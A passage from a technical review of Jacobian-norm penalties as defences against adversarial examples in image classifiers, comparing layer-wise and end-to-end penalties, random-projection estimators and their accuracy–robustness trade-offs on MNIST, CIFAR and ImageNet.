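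The paper defines distortion as the mean squared change per pixel, (1/n) Σ(x′_i − x_i)². This is almost certainly a misprint for its square root, which Szegedy and colleagues use. Without the square root, a distortion of 0.084 would mean a typical change of 0.29 per pixel, about five times what Szegedy and colleagues found on a similar network. The square root also fits a later replication in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024), which reports an average distortion of 0.089 for the same kind of attack on a 200-200-10 network, close to Gu and Rigazio's 0.087.

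| Model | Test error, original | Test error, penalised | Distortion, original | Distortion, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N100-100-10 | 1.8% | 2.3% | 0.084 | 0.107 |
| N200-200-10 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.087 | 0.102 |
| AE400-10 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.098 | 0.106 |
| ConvNet | 0.9% | 1.2% | 0.095 | 0.106 |

The attack still fooled the penalised networks on every image. The average distortion it needed rose by 27% for N100-100-10, 17% for N200-200-10, 12% for ConvNet and 8% for AE400-10. The largest of these gains raised the average Euclidean length of the perturbation from about 2.4 to 3.0. Three of the four networks also made between a quarter and a third more errors on clean images. Gu and Rigazio describe this as no significant loss, which is fair in percentage points but understates the relative increase in errors.

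The gains from the penalty also look small next to the differences between studies. Fooling Szegedy and colleagues' undefended 100-100-10 network, which used sigmoid units, took a distortion of 0.058, while fooling Gu and Rigazio's undefended ReLU version took 0.084. That difference of 0.026 comes from the details of the networks, their training and the attack, and it is larger than the 0.023 gained from the penalty. The same is true of the 200-200-10 and autoencoder models.

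A second comparison on N200-200-10 tested the penalty against Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, added during training.

| Training of N200-200-10 | Test error | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6% | 0.087 |
| Noise in the input | 1.8% | 0.095 |
| Noise in the input and all hidden layers | 2.0% | 0.099 |
| Layer-wise penalty | 2.0% | 0.102 |
| Layer-wise penalty and noise in the input | 2.2% | 0.108 |

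Adding noise to every layer achieved four fifths of the penalty's gain at the same test error. Gu and Rigazio don't report how much results varied between training runs, so the remaining difference of 0.003 may be chance. They knew that training with slight input noise amounts to the end-to-end penalty they had wanted, but they preferred a deterministic penalty because noise needs many passes through the data.

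All five rows lie close to a straight line, with each extra 0.1 percentage points of test error matched by an increase of about 0.0035 in the distortion needed to fool the network. So the penalty may have done little more than trade accuracy for distortion at that rate. Szegedy and colleagues had seen a similar trade-off with ordinary weight decay. As they strengthened it on a linear MNIST classifier, the distortion needed rose from 0.062 to 0.14 and test error rose from 7.4% to 20%.

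Gu and Rigazio called for further study of how much performance the layer-wise penalty loses compared with the end-to-end one. Their own experiments don't measure this loss, because they never trained a network with the end-to-end penalty.

### What the critics said

The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes the Deep Contractive Network as perhaps one of the earliest defences. Other researchers soon judged it inadequate, but their objections differ, and some are less specific than they may seem.

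Goodfellow and colleagues made the earliest and mildest comment, in the same month. They credit Gu and Rigazio with first steps towards resistant models, and add that no model had yet achieved resistance while keeping state-of-the-art accuracy on clean inputs. That remark applies to the whole field, not specifically to the layer-wise penalty.

In *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015) say more directly that the model seems more robust but usually loses accuracy and trains slowly. (They also present their own method as the first general one to penalise the gradient of the loss with respect to the input in complex models, although Drucker and Le Cun had done so 24 years earlier.) *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017) also says that the penalty tends to reduce test accuracy, and that it can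 be hard to compute efficiently when layers are wide.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, repeat Gu and Rigazio's admission that the penalty limits the network's capacity, but do not measure the effect. They separately object that double backpropagation slows training and constrains the network only very near the training examples. The layer-wise penalty also constrains the network only near those examples, because it too uses derivatives at the training points. Papernot and colleagues propose defensive distillation instead.

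In the paper that broke that defence, Carlini and Wagner list Gu and Rigazio's work among early attempts that "failed or provided only marginal robustness improvements". They don't mention accuracy, and they didn't run their attack on a contractive network. "Marginal" reasonably describes an 8% to 27% increase in distortion, but it is based on Gu and Rigazio's figures rather than a stronger test.

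### A layer-wise penalty returns in 2026

Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, proposes a layer-wise Jacobian penalty as a general-purpose regulariser. For a network with L layers it is

(1/L) × sum over layers and units of φ′(z_i)² ‖W_i‖²,

where φ′(z_i) is the slope of the activation function at unit i and W_i is the unit's row of weights. With sigmoid units, each layer's term is exactly Rifai and colleagues' formula. The whole expression is Gu and Rigazio's penalty with the norms squared, averaged over the layers and given one shared weight. Martnishn calls the combination underexplored and does not cite the Deep Contractive Network.

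The main changes are the purpose and the scale of the testing. Martnishn ran 960 experiments, covering every combination of four activation functions, six regularisation settings (including none), eight datasets and five random seeds. The networks were all small and fully connected, with two or three hidden layers, and the penalty weight was always about 0.003. Average accuracy was 76.70% with the penalty and 76.27% with no regularisation. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, reached 76.55%. Spectral normalisation, which limits the spectral norm of each layer's weights, reached 76.43%, and an input-gradient penalty reached 76.36%.

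The penalty's improvement over no regularisation is statistically clear (p < 0.001), but its differences from dropout and spectral normalisation could be due to chance (p = 0.19 and 0.18). More than half of the penalty's average lead over the other settings comes from one dataset, a version of MNIST with 3,500 training images and 40% of the labels corrupted.

With 7,000 training images, accuracy on clean MNIST was 0.42 percentage points higher with the layer-wise penalty than the average of the other settings. Such a penalty therefore need not reduce clean accuracy, at least when it is mild and training data are scarce. Gu and Rigazio's penalty reduced clean accuracy on three of their four networks.

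Martnishn ran no adversarial attacks. The noisy datasets contain wrong labels or random noise, and Martnishn warns against extending the results to adversarial perturbations without further testing. A penalty mild enough to preserve accuracy may not hinder an attacker.

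## How is the whole network's Jacobian penalised at an affordable cost?

Gu and Rigazio wanted to penalise the Jacobian of the whole network but thought it would take too much computation. Hoffman and colleagues made it practical by replacing the full Jacobian with one random combination of its rows at each training step.

### Where the cost comes from

Backpropagation starts from a single number, so each backward pass gives only one row of the Jacobian. Computing the full Jacobian of a classifier with C classes therefore takes C passes, which means 10 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

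Training must then differentiate a second time, through all of these passes, to find how the penalty changes with each weight. This is double backpropagation, with C backward passes in the first round instead of one.

In *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017) estimate that computing the whole Jacobian takes about as much computation as C parallel runs of the network. In a later version, they add that standard software doesn't share intermediate results between the Jacobian's rows, so memory use also grows with the number of classes. According to Hoffman and colleagues, Sokolić and colleagues computed the exact penalty in 2017 but returned to a layer-wise one for a task with many classes.

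In a ReLU network, the logits are piecewise linear in the input, so a small change to a bias leaves their Jacobian unchanged unless it switches a unit on or off. The second differentiation therefore gives the biases no gradient from the penalty on the logits' Jacobian, and the penalty jumps whenever a unit switches. Varga and colleagues saw no training problems that they could attribute to these jumps.

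### One random projection instead of C rows

Let z be the vector of logits and v a vector of length 1 with one entry per class. The product v · z is a single number, so one backward pass is enough to differentiate it with respect to the input. The result is vJ, the sum of the Jacobian's rows weighted by the entries of v. Its squared length is

‖vJ‖² = sum over k and l of v_k v_l (J_k · J_l).

Now let v point in a uniformly random direction. For two different classes, v_k v_l averages zero, because v_k is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever the value of v_l. The squares v_k² add up to 1 and all have the same average, which must be 1/C. Only the squared lengths of the rows remain, each multiplied by 1/C, so

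‖J‖_F² = C × average of ‖vJ‖².

The toy classifier from the earlier sections has Jacobian rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and its squared Frobenius norm is 3. Three perpendicular unit vectors give these estimates:

| v | vJ | 3 × ‖vJ‖² |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, −1)/√2 | (√2, 0) | 6 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1) | 3 |
| (1, 0, 1)/√2 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The third estimate is zero because the rows of classes 1 and 3 cancel. The mean of the three estimates is 3, the true value. Any full set of perpendicular unit vectors would give the same mean. The exact method corresponds to the set in which each vector picks out one class.

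In training, Hoffman and colleagues use the estimator as follows:

1. Run a batch of images through the network and compute the logits and the ordinary loss.
2. For each image, draw C numbers from a standard normal distribution and divide them by the length of the vector they form. This gives a unit vector v in a uniformly random direction.
3. Add up v · z over the batch and differentiate the sum with respect to the images. If each image's logits depend only on that image, a single backward pass gives vJ for every image.
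4. Multiply each squared length ‖vJ‖² by C and average over the batch. To use several projections, repeat steps 2 to 4 and average the results.
5. Multiply by λ/2, add the ordinary loss, and differentiate the total with respect to the weights. This pass also goes back through step 3, so the software must keep that step's intermediate results.

The factor C in step 4 is easy to omit. Hoffman and colleagues include it in their algorithm but leave it out of the displayed formula for the sampled estimate. Code based on that formula would give an average of 1 for the toy classifier instead of 3. With ten classes, it would apply only a tenth of the intended penalty.

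Varga and colleagues had already used the same kind of projection, usually without scaling the random vector to length 1. Without that scaling, each v_k² averages 1, so the estimate needs no factor C. Penalty weights from different papers can therefore be compared only after checking the scaling of v, the factor C and the factor ½ in step 5.

### How noisy is one projection?

The estimates of 6, 3 and 0 show that a single projection can be far off. Hoffman and colleagues prove that the variance of the estimate, divided by its squared mean, is at most

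2(C − 1)/(C + 2).

For ten classes, the variance can reach 1.5 times the square of the true value, which makes the standard deviation 122% of the true value. This maximum approaches 141% as the number of classes grows, and it occurs when all the Jacobian's rows are multiples of one another. If the rows are perpendicular and equally long, every projection gives the exact answer. The toy classifier lies in between, with a standard deviation of 1.55, or 52% of the true value.

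Averaging over a batch reduces this noise. With 100 images whose Jacobians have similar norms, the error from the projections falls to at most about 12% for ten classes. The estimate is also correct on average, so errors at successive training steps tend to cancel, but only if the penalty uses the squared norm. Gu and Rigazio's formula uses the unsquared norm, which this method underestimates on average. In the example, the square roots of 6, 3 and 0 average 1.39 instead of √3, or 1.73.

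Hoffman and colleagues compared one projection, three projections and the exact penalty on a small convolutional MNIST network, with batches of 100 images and five runs each. Test accuracy and the Jacobian's norm on test images were nearly the same in all three. Varga and colleagues also found nearly equal accuracy with 2,000 MNIST training images, 97.79% with one projection and 97.76% with the exact penalty. Neither comparison measured robustness under attack.

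With one projection, training the MNIST network took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training. The largest factor Hoffman and colleagues observed was about 2, for ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They say the approximation takes orders of magnitude less computation than the exact penalty. That is plausible for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but with ten classes the number of first-round backward passes falls only tenfold. For fully connected networks, they also derive an exact formula for the penalty's gradient that needs no random vectors.

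In *Generalizing and Improving Jacobian and Hessian Regularization*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2022) argue that the noise does harm training, and they penalise the spectral norm instead. Repeatedly multiplying a random vector by JJᵀ turns it towards the combination of logits that is most sensitive to the input, and the Lanczos algorithm uses the intermediate vectors to find that combination in a few steps. For the toy classifier, this combination is v = (1, 0, −1)/√2, which gives ‖vJ‖² = 2, the squared spectral norm. Each multiplication by JJᵀ needs a backward pass and a forward pass that also computes derivatives.

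Cui and colleagues report much better results than earlier methods under 20-step PGD, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes). But their method changes the norm as well as the estimator, so lower noise need not be the reason. Their variance formula also assumes random vectors that have not been scaled to length 1. For the toy classifier it gives a variance of 10, while unit vectors give 2.4. (Varga and colleagues noticed no difference in practice between scaled and unscaled vectors.)

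### Logits, probabilities or loss

An input-gradient penalty also needs only one backward pass in its first round, because the loss is a single number. It too is a projection of the Jacobian, but the network's own errors determine the direction. For a correct class c, the cross-entropy loss is

loss = −z_c + log(sum over k of e^{z_k}).

Its derivative with respect to logit k is p_k − y_k, where p_k is the predicted probability and y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. By the chain rule,

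gradient of the loss = (p − y) J.

This is the earlier sum over rival classes, written as a projection. For the toy classifier, p − y is (−0.064, 0.047, 0.017). p − y shrinks towards zero as the network becomes confident in the right answer, so training can reduce an input-gradient penalty without making the logits less sensitive to the input.

A third option is to penalise the Jacobian of the probabilities. Its row for class k is

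p_k × (J_k − sum over l of p_l J_l).

The Jacobian of the class probabilities also approaches zero as one probability approaches 1. The probability penalty uses every row of this matrix, but the loss penalty uses only the correct class's row, because the loss gradient is that row divided by −p_c, where p_c is the correct class's probability.

The next table compares the three squared norms for the toy classifier, before and after multiplying all its logits by ten.

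| Derivative of | Original logits | Logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 3 | 300 |
| Probabilities | 0.0125 | 3.5 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Loss | 0.0087 | 1.8 × 10⁻²⁴ |

The classifier is equally easy to fool in both columns, yet all three penalties differ between them. The penalty on logits increases with scale, which discourages the scale from growing. The other two decrease, which encourages growth until they are so small that they have almost no effect.

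Varga and colleagues expected this vanishing effect to make penalties on probabilities and loss harder to tune. In their experiment with 2,000 MNIST images, mean accuracy over ten randomly chosen training sets was 97.63% with the full penalty on probabilities, 97.76% with the full penalty on logits and 97.79% with the random projection. Only the difference between the random projection and the penalty on probabilities was statistically significant, so the comparison between logits and probabilities is inconclusive.

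The penalty on the loss did better than this reasoning suggests. In another comparison, on 2,000 MNIST images, it reached 97.89% accuracy, against 97.79% for the random projection and 97.39% for the unpenalised network. On 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, the random projection did best with 59.24%, followed by the loss penalty with 57.45% and the unpenalised network with 55.63%. The best weight for the loss penalty was 50 on MNIST and 1 on CIFAR-10; for the random projection it was 0.03 and 0.003. Varga and colleagues found the loss penalty more sensitive to its weight and suspected that imperfect tuning had lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10.

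With the full CIFAR-10 training set and data augmentation (randomly flipped and shifted images), the loss penalty reached 94.14% accuracy at its best weight, compared with 93.74% for the random projection and 93.71% for the unpenalised network. These are single runs, so the differences may be due to chance. All these experiments measure accuracy on clean images, so they don't show which penalty protects better against attacks.

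### Finite differences instead of double backpropagation

Both the random projection and the input-gradient penalty still require double backpropagation. *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (Finlay and Oberman, 2019) avoids this for the loss gradient by measuring how much the loss changes over a short step.

They first compute the loss gradient with an ordinary backward pass and scale it to length 1, which gives a direction d. They then treat d as a constant and evaluate the loss a distance h away:

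‖gradient of the loss‖² ≈ ((loss(x + hd) − loss(x)) / h)².

The right-hand side contains only two loss values, so one ordinary backward pass gives its derivatives with respect to the weights. To defend against L∞ attacks, d is replaced with the signs of the gradient's entries, divided by √N for N inputs. The formula then estimates the gradient's squared L1 norm, divided by N.

Finlay and Oberman set h to 0.01 in their experiments. For the toy classifier, this step gives an estimate of 0.0088, close to the exact 0.0087. A step of 1 would give 0.038, because the loss rises faster and faster along d. They see this error as an advantage, since the penalty then also discourages curvature, which an exact gradient at the data point would miss. The benefit is limited because a step of 0.01 covers only a fiftieth of the common L2 budget of 0.5. Also, where the gradient is exactly zero, they set d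 to zero, so the estimate is zero however sharply the loss curves.

The method was about 10% faster than double backpropagation on MNIST-sized networks and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks. Training a CIFAR-10 network still took just over five hours, compared with 2.1 hours without a defence and 11 to 12 hours with seven-step adversarial training. On ImageNet, training time on four GPUs rose from 20.3 hours to between 32.6 and 33.9 hours. This 61% to 67% increase is larger than the 50% Finlay and Oberman give in their introduction.

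### Penalising the most influential input

The Frobenius norm adds up the sensitivity to every input, whereas Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, penalise only the sensitivity to the most influential input. The length of a Jacobian column measures how far the logits move per unit change in one input, and their penalty uses the square of the largest column length. They call this largest length the two-to-infinity norm because they write the Jacobian transposed, with one row per input. The toy classifier's columns, (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, 0), have lengths √2 and 1, so its norm is √2.

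The squared column lengths are the diagonal entries of JᵀJ, a matrix with one row and one column per input. That matrix is too large to compute at every training step, so they estimate its diagonal. They draw a vector X whose entries are randomly +1 or −1, compute JᵀJX, and multiply the result by X entry by entry. Entry i becomes

(JᵀJ)_ii + sum over j ≠ i of X_i X_j (JᵀJ)_ij.

The sum averages to zero, leaving the squared length of column i. After averaging over several random vectors, the method selects the input with the largest estimate and computes its column length exactly. The result cannot exceed the true norm, but it can fall short if the method selects the wrong input. On synthetic matrices with a clear largest row, reliable estimates took about 400 matrix-vector products. Training used only five, four for the search and one for the exact length, so the penalty probably often acts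 on an input that is influential but not the most influential.

They trained a wide residual network (a convolutional network with shortcut connections) on CIFAR-100 and on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. FGSM and PGD had an L∞ budget of 2/255, and PGD took only two steps.

| Penalty | CIFAR-100: clean | FGSM | PGD | TinyImageNet: clean | FGSM | PGD |
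|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5 | 24.4 | 11.7 | 57.8 | 30.4 | 20.2 |
| Frobenius | 75.7 | 23.5 | 13.3 | 58.6 | 31.1 | 20.7 |
| Spectral | 75.7 | 23.3 | 11.3 | 57.4 | 30.0 | 20.0 |
| Infinity | 75.8 | 23.7 | 11.1 | 57.1 | 29.6 | 19.7 |
| Two-to-infinity | 77.3 | 26.9 | 14.5 | 59.6 | 31.0 | 23.4 |

The two-to-infinity penalty scores highest in every column except FGSM on TinyImageNet, where the Frobenius penalty is 0.1 points ahead. It also raises clean accuracy by almost two points on both datasets. When Tsyganov and colleagues applied the penalty only once every 50 training steps on CIFAR-100, it added negligible training time and still improved clean accuracy by up to one point.

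The results are weak evidence of robustness. The attack is mild, with only two steps of PGD and a quarter of the usual 8/255 budget, yet the best CIFAR-100 network still misclassifies more than 85% of the attacked images. The norm also does not match the attack. A column's length measures how strongly the output responds to a change in one input, so the largest column limits the effect of an attacker whose changes must add up to a small total. Under an L∞ budget, the attacker can change every input at once, and the effects of thousands of short columns can add up.

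The other three penalties barely changed the networks. A penalty weight that was too small would explain the Frobenius penalty's small effect more easily than noise in the random projection, which is an unlikely cause. Tsyganov and colleagues report that the squared Frobenius norm of the CIFAR-100 network's Jacobian was about 32 times its squared spectral norm. If that ratio is typical of individual images, Hoffman and colleagues' variance formula gives one projection a standard deviation of at most about 20% of the true value, far below the worst case of about 140% for 100 classes.

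## What did the full penalty gain, and what did it cost in accuracy?

Jakubovitz and Giryes in 2018 and Hoffman and colleagues in 2019 trained networks with a penalty on the end-to-end Jacobian and then attacked them, which was the test Gu and Rigazio had left out. Attackers needed clearly larger perturbations, and clean accuracy changed by less than 1.5 percentage points at the penalty weights the two teams chose. Both teams also reported that the penalty beat adversarial training, but they compared it with very weak versions.

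### Adding the penalty in a second training phase

Jakubovitz and Giryes first trained each network normally until its accuracy was high and stable, then continued training with the penalty added to the loss. This schedule limits the extra computation to the second phase and also works on pretrained networks.

Saving the penalty for a second phase of training made little difference on MNIST, although the paper presents that phase as important for accuracy. A network trained with the penalty from the start reached 98.35% accuracy, and one trained with it only in the second phase reached 98.44%, a gap of nine test images in 10,000. The average perturbation DeepFool needed to change the network's prediction, as a fraction of the image's Euclidean length, was 0.329 for the first network and 0.342 for the second.

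The MNIST network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and the network for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had eight convolutional and two fully connected layers. The penalty weight λ was 0.1 on MNIST, 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on CIFAR-100. The table gives clean accuracy and DeepFool's average relative distortion.

| Training | MNIST: accuracy | Distortion | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Distortion | CIFAR-100: accuracy | Distortion |
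|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.08% | 0.207 | 88.79% | 0.0121 | 59.64% | 0.0061 |
| Adversarial training | 99.03% | 0.224 | 88.88% | 0.0123 | 60.67% | 0.0123 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 99.25% | 0.234 | 88.56% | 0.0143 | 62.55% | 0.0076 |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 98.64% | 0.290 | 88.91% | 0.0208 | – | – |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.44% | 0.342 | 89.16% | 0.0342 | 59.20% | 0.0155 |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial training | 98.00% | 0.363 | 88.49% | 0.0603 | 60.38% | 0.0334 |

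The Jacobian penalty multiplied the distortion by 1.66 on MNIST, 2.8 on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 on CIFAR-100. If CIFAR-10 pixels run from 0 to 1 and are typically about 0.5, an image's L2 norm is about 28, so the average perturbation grew from roughly 0.3 to 0.9. The new average exceeds the common L2 budget of 0.5, though the perturbations for individual images may not.

Accuracy fell slightly on MNIST, but the number of misclassified clean test images rose by 70%, from 92 before the second phase to 156 after it. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by 0.37 points, which could easily be chance or an effect of the extra training rather than the penalty.

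### Comparing penalties at equal accuracy

The MNIST comparison with the other two penalties is slightly uneven. The Jacobian penalty's result comes from the two-phase schedule, while the results listed for the input-gradient and cross-Lipschitz penalties come from training with the penalty from the start. Both of these did better with two phases, when the input-gradient penalty reached 99.44% accuracy with a distortion of 0.240 and the cross-Lipschitz penalty reached 98.91% with 0.300.

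Networks trained with the Jacobian penalty still take the largest perturbations to fool, but they also lose the most accuracy. With a smaller λ of 0.02, the penalty reached 98.76% accuracy and a distortion of 0.289, both slightly worse than with the two-phase cross-Lipschitz penalty. The differences are small and come from single figures without error bars, so the two penalties seem about equally good on MNIST.

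On CIFAR-10 the Jacobian penalty's lead is more convincing. With λ = 0.1 it gave 89.16% accuracy and a distortion of 0.0269, against 88.91% and 0.0208 for the cross-Lipschitz penalty. A different schedule seems unlikely to close that gap, since training in two phases improved the cross-Lipschitz distortion on MNIST by only 3%. Jakubovitz and Giryes omitted the cross-Lipschitz penalty on CIFAR-100 because their implementation took too long to compute it for 100 classes. As shown earlier, the penalty itself does not have this limit.

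Penalising the whole network seems to give a better trade-off between robustness and accuracy than Gu and Rigazio's layer-wise penalty. At best, their penalty increased distortion by 27%, and the network made 28% more errors on clean images. With λ = 0.01, the end-to-end penalty also increased distortion by 27%, but the network made only 12% more errors. The networks and attacks differed, so this comparison is only rough.

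### What happens as the penalty gets stronger

Jakubovitz and Giryes also varied λ, which gives a curve of accuracy against distortion. These are some of the points on it:

| λ | MNIST: accuracy | Distortion | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.08% | 0.207 | 88.79% | 0.0121 |
| 0.01 | 98.97% | 0.263 | 88.76% | 0.0180 |
| 0.05 | 98.62% | 0.324 | 88.73% | 0.0244 |
| 0.1 | 98.44% | 0.342 | 89.16% | 0.0269 |
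| 0.5 | 96.92% | 0.335 | 89.16% | 0.0342 |
| 1 | 95.24% | 0.335 | 87.82% | 0.0408 |
| 2 | – | – | 86.30% | 0.0483 |
| 5 | – | – | 81.46% | 0.0460 |

On CIFAR-10, the distortion needed to fool the network nearly triples before accuracy starts to fall. Raising λ from 0.5 to 2 increases the distortion by another 41% but lowers accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. At λ = 5, accuracy drops a further 4.8 points and the network becomes slightly easier to fool. On MNIST, the turning point comes much earlier, at about λ = 0.1.

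A stronger penalty can make a network easier to fool, because it can shrink the margin as well as the Jacobian's norm, and the distance bound derived earlier divides the margin by the norm. If a larger λ halves the norm and shrinks the margin by 30%, the estimated distance grows by 40%. If the margin shrinks by 60% instead, the distance falls by 20%. If an image's margin drops below zero, the network misclassifies that image without any attack.

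The penalty seems to shrink margins a lot. At λ = 0.1 on MNIST, the average Jacobian norm at the test images fell by a factor of 4.4, but distortion rose by a factor of only 1.66. If distance follows the bound, the typical margin must have fallen by a factor of about 2.7. Much of the reduction in the norm therefore came from the useless rescaling of the logits described earlier.

Why would margins eventually shrink faster than the norm? A likely reason is the way cross-entropy behaves when all the logits are close to zero. Normally, an image that the network already classifies confidently has little influence on training, and a borderline image has a lot. With *K* classes and very small logits, however,

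loss ≈ ln K − (correct logit − average logit),

so every image pulls on the weights about equally hard. Training then favours whatever raises the average margin for the least sensitivity, even if the difficult images end up on the wrong side of a boundary. This would explain the falling accuracy as well as the falling distortion, but Jakubovitz and Giryes don't report margins along the curve, so it remains a conjecture. Whether better training could avoid the loss of accuracy altogether is a separate question.

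### Penalising earlier layers, and other points in input space

Jakubovitz and Giryes also tested whether the penalty has to act on the logits. They instead penalised the derivatives of a hidden layer's outputs with respect to the image, whereas Gu and Rigazio's penalty used derivatives with respect to the layer before.

Penalising the last hidden layer of the MNIST network gave 98.75% accuracy and a distortion of 0.282. Penalising the layer before that gave 98.51% and 0.232, not far above the undefended network's 0.207. The paper attributes the smaller distortion to the layers after the penalised one, which are free to scale the signal back up.

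To prevent this workaround at the last hidden layer, they fixed the final layer's weights as perpendicular vectors of length 1. Distortion rose slightly, to 0.296, but accuracy fell to 97.10%. Fixing the weights without any penalty lowered accuracy to 98.23%.

They conclude that the logits are clearly the best place for the penalty, but the evidence is weaker for the comparison with the last hidden layer. Penalizing that layer gave 98.75% and 0.282, almost the same as the logit penalty's results at λ = 0.02, so the two may lie on nearly the same curve. It even did better against one attack, JSMA. But the layer has 1,024 outputs instead of ten, so its Jacobian takes far more computation, and they had to cut the batch size from 500 images to 50. Penalizing the layer before it, which has 3,136 outputs, takes more computation and is plainly less effective.

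They also tried applying the penalty at perturbed images and at points where the Jacobian's norm is largest, but applying it at the original images worked best. This is surprising, because an adversarial example lies away from the original image, and in theory the derivatives should be small at both. They leave explaining this to future work.

### FGSM and one-pixel-at-a-time attacks

Under FGSM, networks trained with the Jacobian penalty stayed more accurate on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 than networks trained with either of the other two penalties or with adversarial training. Combining the Jacobian penalty with adversarial training did better still. FGSM takes only one step, so these results add little to the DeepFool evidence.

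The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) repeatedly changes the pixel whose change most favours a chosen wrong class. Jakubovitz and Giryes allowed 80 such steps on MNIST and 200 on CIFAR-10. Against this attack, the Jacobian penalty beat all three rival defences on CIFAR-10, but the input-gradient penalty did better on MNIST.

Their explanation for the MNIST result is that JSMA is designed to change few pixels, while the full penalty protects against changes of small Euclidean length. Changing one pixel by 1 has the same Euclidean length as changing 100 pixels by 0.1, but the first is far better for JSMA because it changes fewer pixels. The argument is sound, but it can't explain why the input-gradient penalty did better, because that penalty also uses the Euclidean norm.

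### Training with the penalty from the start

Hoffman and colleagues used the random projection described in the previous section and applied the penalty throughout training. On MNIST they trained a small convolutional network with tanh activations. On CIFAR-10 they trained ResNet-18 and a ReLU network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers. They chose λ = 0.01 on MNIST based on clean accuracy and resistance to random noise, and used the same value on CIFAR-10 without further tuning.

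The table gives averages over five runs for the small network on each dataset. The norms are Frobenius norms of the Jacobian on test images.

| Training | MNIST: accuracy | Norm | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 98.9% | 32.9 | 76.8% | 115.1 |
| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 | 77.8% | 29.4 |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 | 80.7% | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 | 75.4% | 4.0 |
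| All three | 99.1% | 1.2 | 78.6% | 5.2 |

The penalty reduced the Jacobian norm about thirtyfold on both datasets. It didn't lower accuracy on MNIST, but it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.4 percentage points, well outside the run-to-run variation. Dropout was the best regulariser for accuracy on CIFAR-10, 5.3 points ahead of the penalty. It also increased the Jacobian norm, so a network can become more accurate and more sensitive at the same time. Combining the penalty with weight decay and dropout recovered some of the accuracy. But there is no result for weight decay and dropout without the penalty, so we can't tell how much the penalty lowered accuracy in that combination.

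With little data, the penalty raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 instead of lowering it. With 30 training images per class, accuracy was 26.6% without regularisation and 30.0% with the penalty. The penalty also helped at one, three and ten images per class, by two to three points. Varga et al. and Martnishn also found mild accuracy gains with small training sets. Limiting sensitivity seems to help when overfitting is the main risk, but to hurt when the network has enough data to use finer detail.

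The penalty also slightly improved accuracy on images from a different dataset. Hoffman and colleagues tested their MNIST-trained networks on 2,007 USPS digits. Accuracy was 80.4% with no regularisation, 81.3% with the Jacobian penalty, 83.3% with weight decay and 85.7% with all three regularisers combined.

They take the smaller norm on MNIST as a sign that the network has moved its decision boundaries further from the images. The norm alone can't show this, because weight decay by itself cut the norm by a factor of seven, yet they observe that weight decay doesn't necessarily push the boundaries outwards. We need the attack results to tell whether the boundaries moved.

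### Attacks on Hoffman and colleagues' networks

For most of their attack experiments, Hoffman and colleagues took 1,000 test images, measured how much each attack had to change each image before the model's label changed, and plotted accuracy against that distance. Their version of PGD takes steps of 1/255 until the label changes, without changing any pixel by more than 32/255 on MNIST or 16/255 on CIFAR-10.

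On MNIST, the penalty improved resistance to both attacks. It did better than the adversarial training it was compared with, and combining the two worked better than either alone. Tests with different values of λ on both datasets showed that the penalty could typically make a network withstand perturbations about twice as large without noticeably reducing its clean accuracy. This gain is of the same order as Jakubovitz and Giryes's, although the baseline here already included weight decay and, except in ResNet-18, dropout.

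On CIFAR-10 the penalty again helped against the Carlini-Wagner attack. Against PGD, adding it to adversarial training gave no consistent benefit once perturbations were large enough to cause many errors. Hoffman and colleagues suspect that this is a result of how PGD works. PGD found larger perturbations than Carlini-Wagner did, so it overestimates the distance to the boundary. If the penalty simplifies the loss surface, PGD would search it more efficiently and overestimate less, which would make the penalised network look worse than it should in comparison with unpenalised ones.

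That is plausible, and the Carlini-Wagner results point the same way, but they don't settle the question. On ResNet-18 the attack, which had not been carefully tuned, found no adversarial example at any distance for some images. We learn little from such failures about how robust the network is on those images.

The ImageNet experiment is preliminary, with ResNet-18 trained only once at each of four penalty weights (0, 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.001). The penalty improved resistance to PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks but had no visible effect on resistance to random noise, although it had clearly helped against noise on MNIST. The researchers guess that the ImageNet network already coped well with noise. The experiment shows that the method runs on 1,000 classes, but single runs are weak evidence for the size of the benefit.

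### Why the two penalty weights are not comparable

On CIFAR-10, Jakubovitz and Giryes used λ = 0.5 and Hoffman and colleagues used λ = 0.01. It would be wrong to conclude that one penalty was fifty times as strong as the other. For a single image, the two penalties are

λ ‖J‖_F and (λ/2) ‖J‖_F².

Reducing the norm by one unit lowers the penalty by λ under the first formula, whatever the norm is, and by about λ times the norm under the second. The squared penalty therefore puts strong pressure on a very sensitive network and less as the network improves, while the pressure from the root penalty stays constant.

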